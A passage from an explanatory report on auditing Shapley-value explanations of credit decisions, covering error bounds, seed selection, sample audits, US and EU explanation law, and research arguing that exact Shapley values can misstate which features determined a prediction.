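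A gap above these limits does not prove dishonesty, since the two sides may have computed different quantities. Sarpong and Commey suggest that investigators of a disagreement first confirm that both sides explain the same output with the same grouping of features, then compare the value functions and baselines, and then measure the approximation error. Only a disagreement that remains after these steps is substantive.

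The comparison is much weaker if each side draws its own background sample. With 1,000 rows each, the allowed gap grows from 0.03 to 0.26. The auditor should therefore run the calculation twice, once with the lender's rows to check the lender's arithmetic, and once with rows the auditor has drawn from the population, which can reveal a biased choice of background data.

If the lender publishes its code and random seed, the auditor can reproduce the figures exactly. But the lender could have tried many seeds and published the most favourable result. Among 1,000 runs, the most extreme estimate in a given direction is typically about three standard errors from the exact value. The auditor can prevent this selection by choosing the seed after the lender has fixed the model and the data.

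Auditors can check a random sample of explanations instead of all of them. If 5% of a lender's explanations are wrong by more than the bounds allow, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The lender must submit all its explanations before the auditor draws the sample.

### Auditors who see only the explanations

An auditor without access to the model can check whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output, if the company supplies both numbers. The auditor can also check whether applicants with identical data received identical explanations. Neither test shows that the individual values are correct; for instance, a company could move 0.05 from gender's attribution to income's without changing the total.

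An auditor who knows only the model's outputs for the applicant and the reference input cannot refute a single explanation whose attributions have the correct total. If the applicant differs from the reference in every feature, there is an additive model that starts from the baseline output and adds each feature's attribution when that feature takes the applicant's value. This model gives the right output for both inputs, and the listed attributions are its exact Shapley values. Only further queries could show that the company's model is different.

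Some regulators can demand such access. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, lets the European Commission's AI Office appoint independent auditors and order companies to provide access to their AI systems. These powers cover systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. They would not normally cover a bank's in-house credit model.

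### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main US and EU rules on explaining credit decisions set no numerical accuracy standard for attributions.

In the United States, a lender that rejects an application must give its principal reasons under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the official interpretation published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. The rule does not require a specific number of reasons, and the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

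The interpretation also allows different ways of selecting reasons from a credit score. A lender may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who scored at or just above the pass mark. It may also use another method that gives substantially similar results. For a scorecard that adds up points, the two comparisons with averages are the same as ranking Shapley values using two different background datasets. They can give different reasons, as the income example showed, and both are acceptable.

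In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular about credit denials based on complex algorithms. In it, the CFPB told lenders that the notice requirement still applied when they used AI, according to *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the regulation, so the withdrawal did not end it.

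*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The article does not mention attributions or error bounds. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from a leasing industry federation, confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

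Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not amend it. But the European Union postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify such systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether a rejected applicant can already rely on Article 86. The article also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company must explain intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. The court suggested that it might be sufficient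 to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. Shapley values do not measure this, as the example of the applicant with both a low income and a past default shows. A company can measure it by running the model on the changed data, which requires no sampling of coalitions.

### Can exact Shapley values mislead?

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object to Shapley values even when they are computed exactly. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the model's prediction, whatever values the other features take. They show that irrelevant features can have nonzero Shapley values and that relevant features can have Shapley values of zero.

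One classifier with three yes-or-no features returns the value of the second feature if the first is 1, and the value of the third if the first is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. The first two features guarantee this output, so the third is irrelevant. Yet under the uniform distribution the third feature has a Shapley value of +1/8, while the first two have values of −1/4 and −3/8.

Létoffé and colleagues describe a case in which the ranking is also wrong by this standard. Their model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1, and otherwise 0, 4 or 7, depending on the other two. For an input whose first feature is 1, only that feature is relevant, but the Shapley values are 0, 0.083 and −0.5. A lender that selected reasons by Shapley value would name the third feature and omit the one that determined the output. Létoffé and colleagues also construct a continuous regression model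 in which the only relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero, so the problem can occur without sudden jumps in the output.

Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP based on its demonstrated effectiveness, its role in scientific discoveries, and more than 34,000 citations. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and a citation count indeed does not refute a counterexample. They call for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP.

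Shapley values and relevance measure different things. In the classifier of Huang and Marques-Silva, learning that the third feature is 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 3/4 if the other features are unknown. The feature's Shapley value of +1/8 correctly reflects this increase, but it misleads a reader who takes it to mean that the feature helped to guarantee the prediction. A lender therefore can't use a Shapley ranking alone as proof of which features determined a decision.

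Another reply is that the counterexamples depend on the value function. In the model with outputs 0, 1, 4 and 7, the baseline Shapley values for the input (1, 1, 2) and the reference (0, 0, 2) are 1, 0 and 0, which agrees with relevance. But if the reference output is 4, the third feature again has a negative value.

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing the game, so that v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Adding features never removes a guarantee, so scores are never negative and therefore cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

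The tool nuSHAP estimates the scores by permutation sampling. For complex models, it checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so an input outside the sample could still violate it. In tests on 11 data sets, the average overlap between nuSHAP's top five features and SHAP's ranged from 0.84 on a small data set of iris flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits, on a measure where 1 means identical rankings.

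The new scores are also harder to compute exactly. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute scores that respect relevance for the logical circuits that allow exact Shapley values in polynomial time. Sampling also cannot prove that a feature is irrelevant, because a relevant feature's score can be exponentially small.
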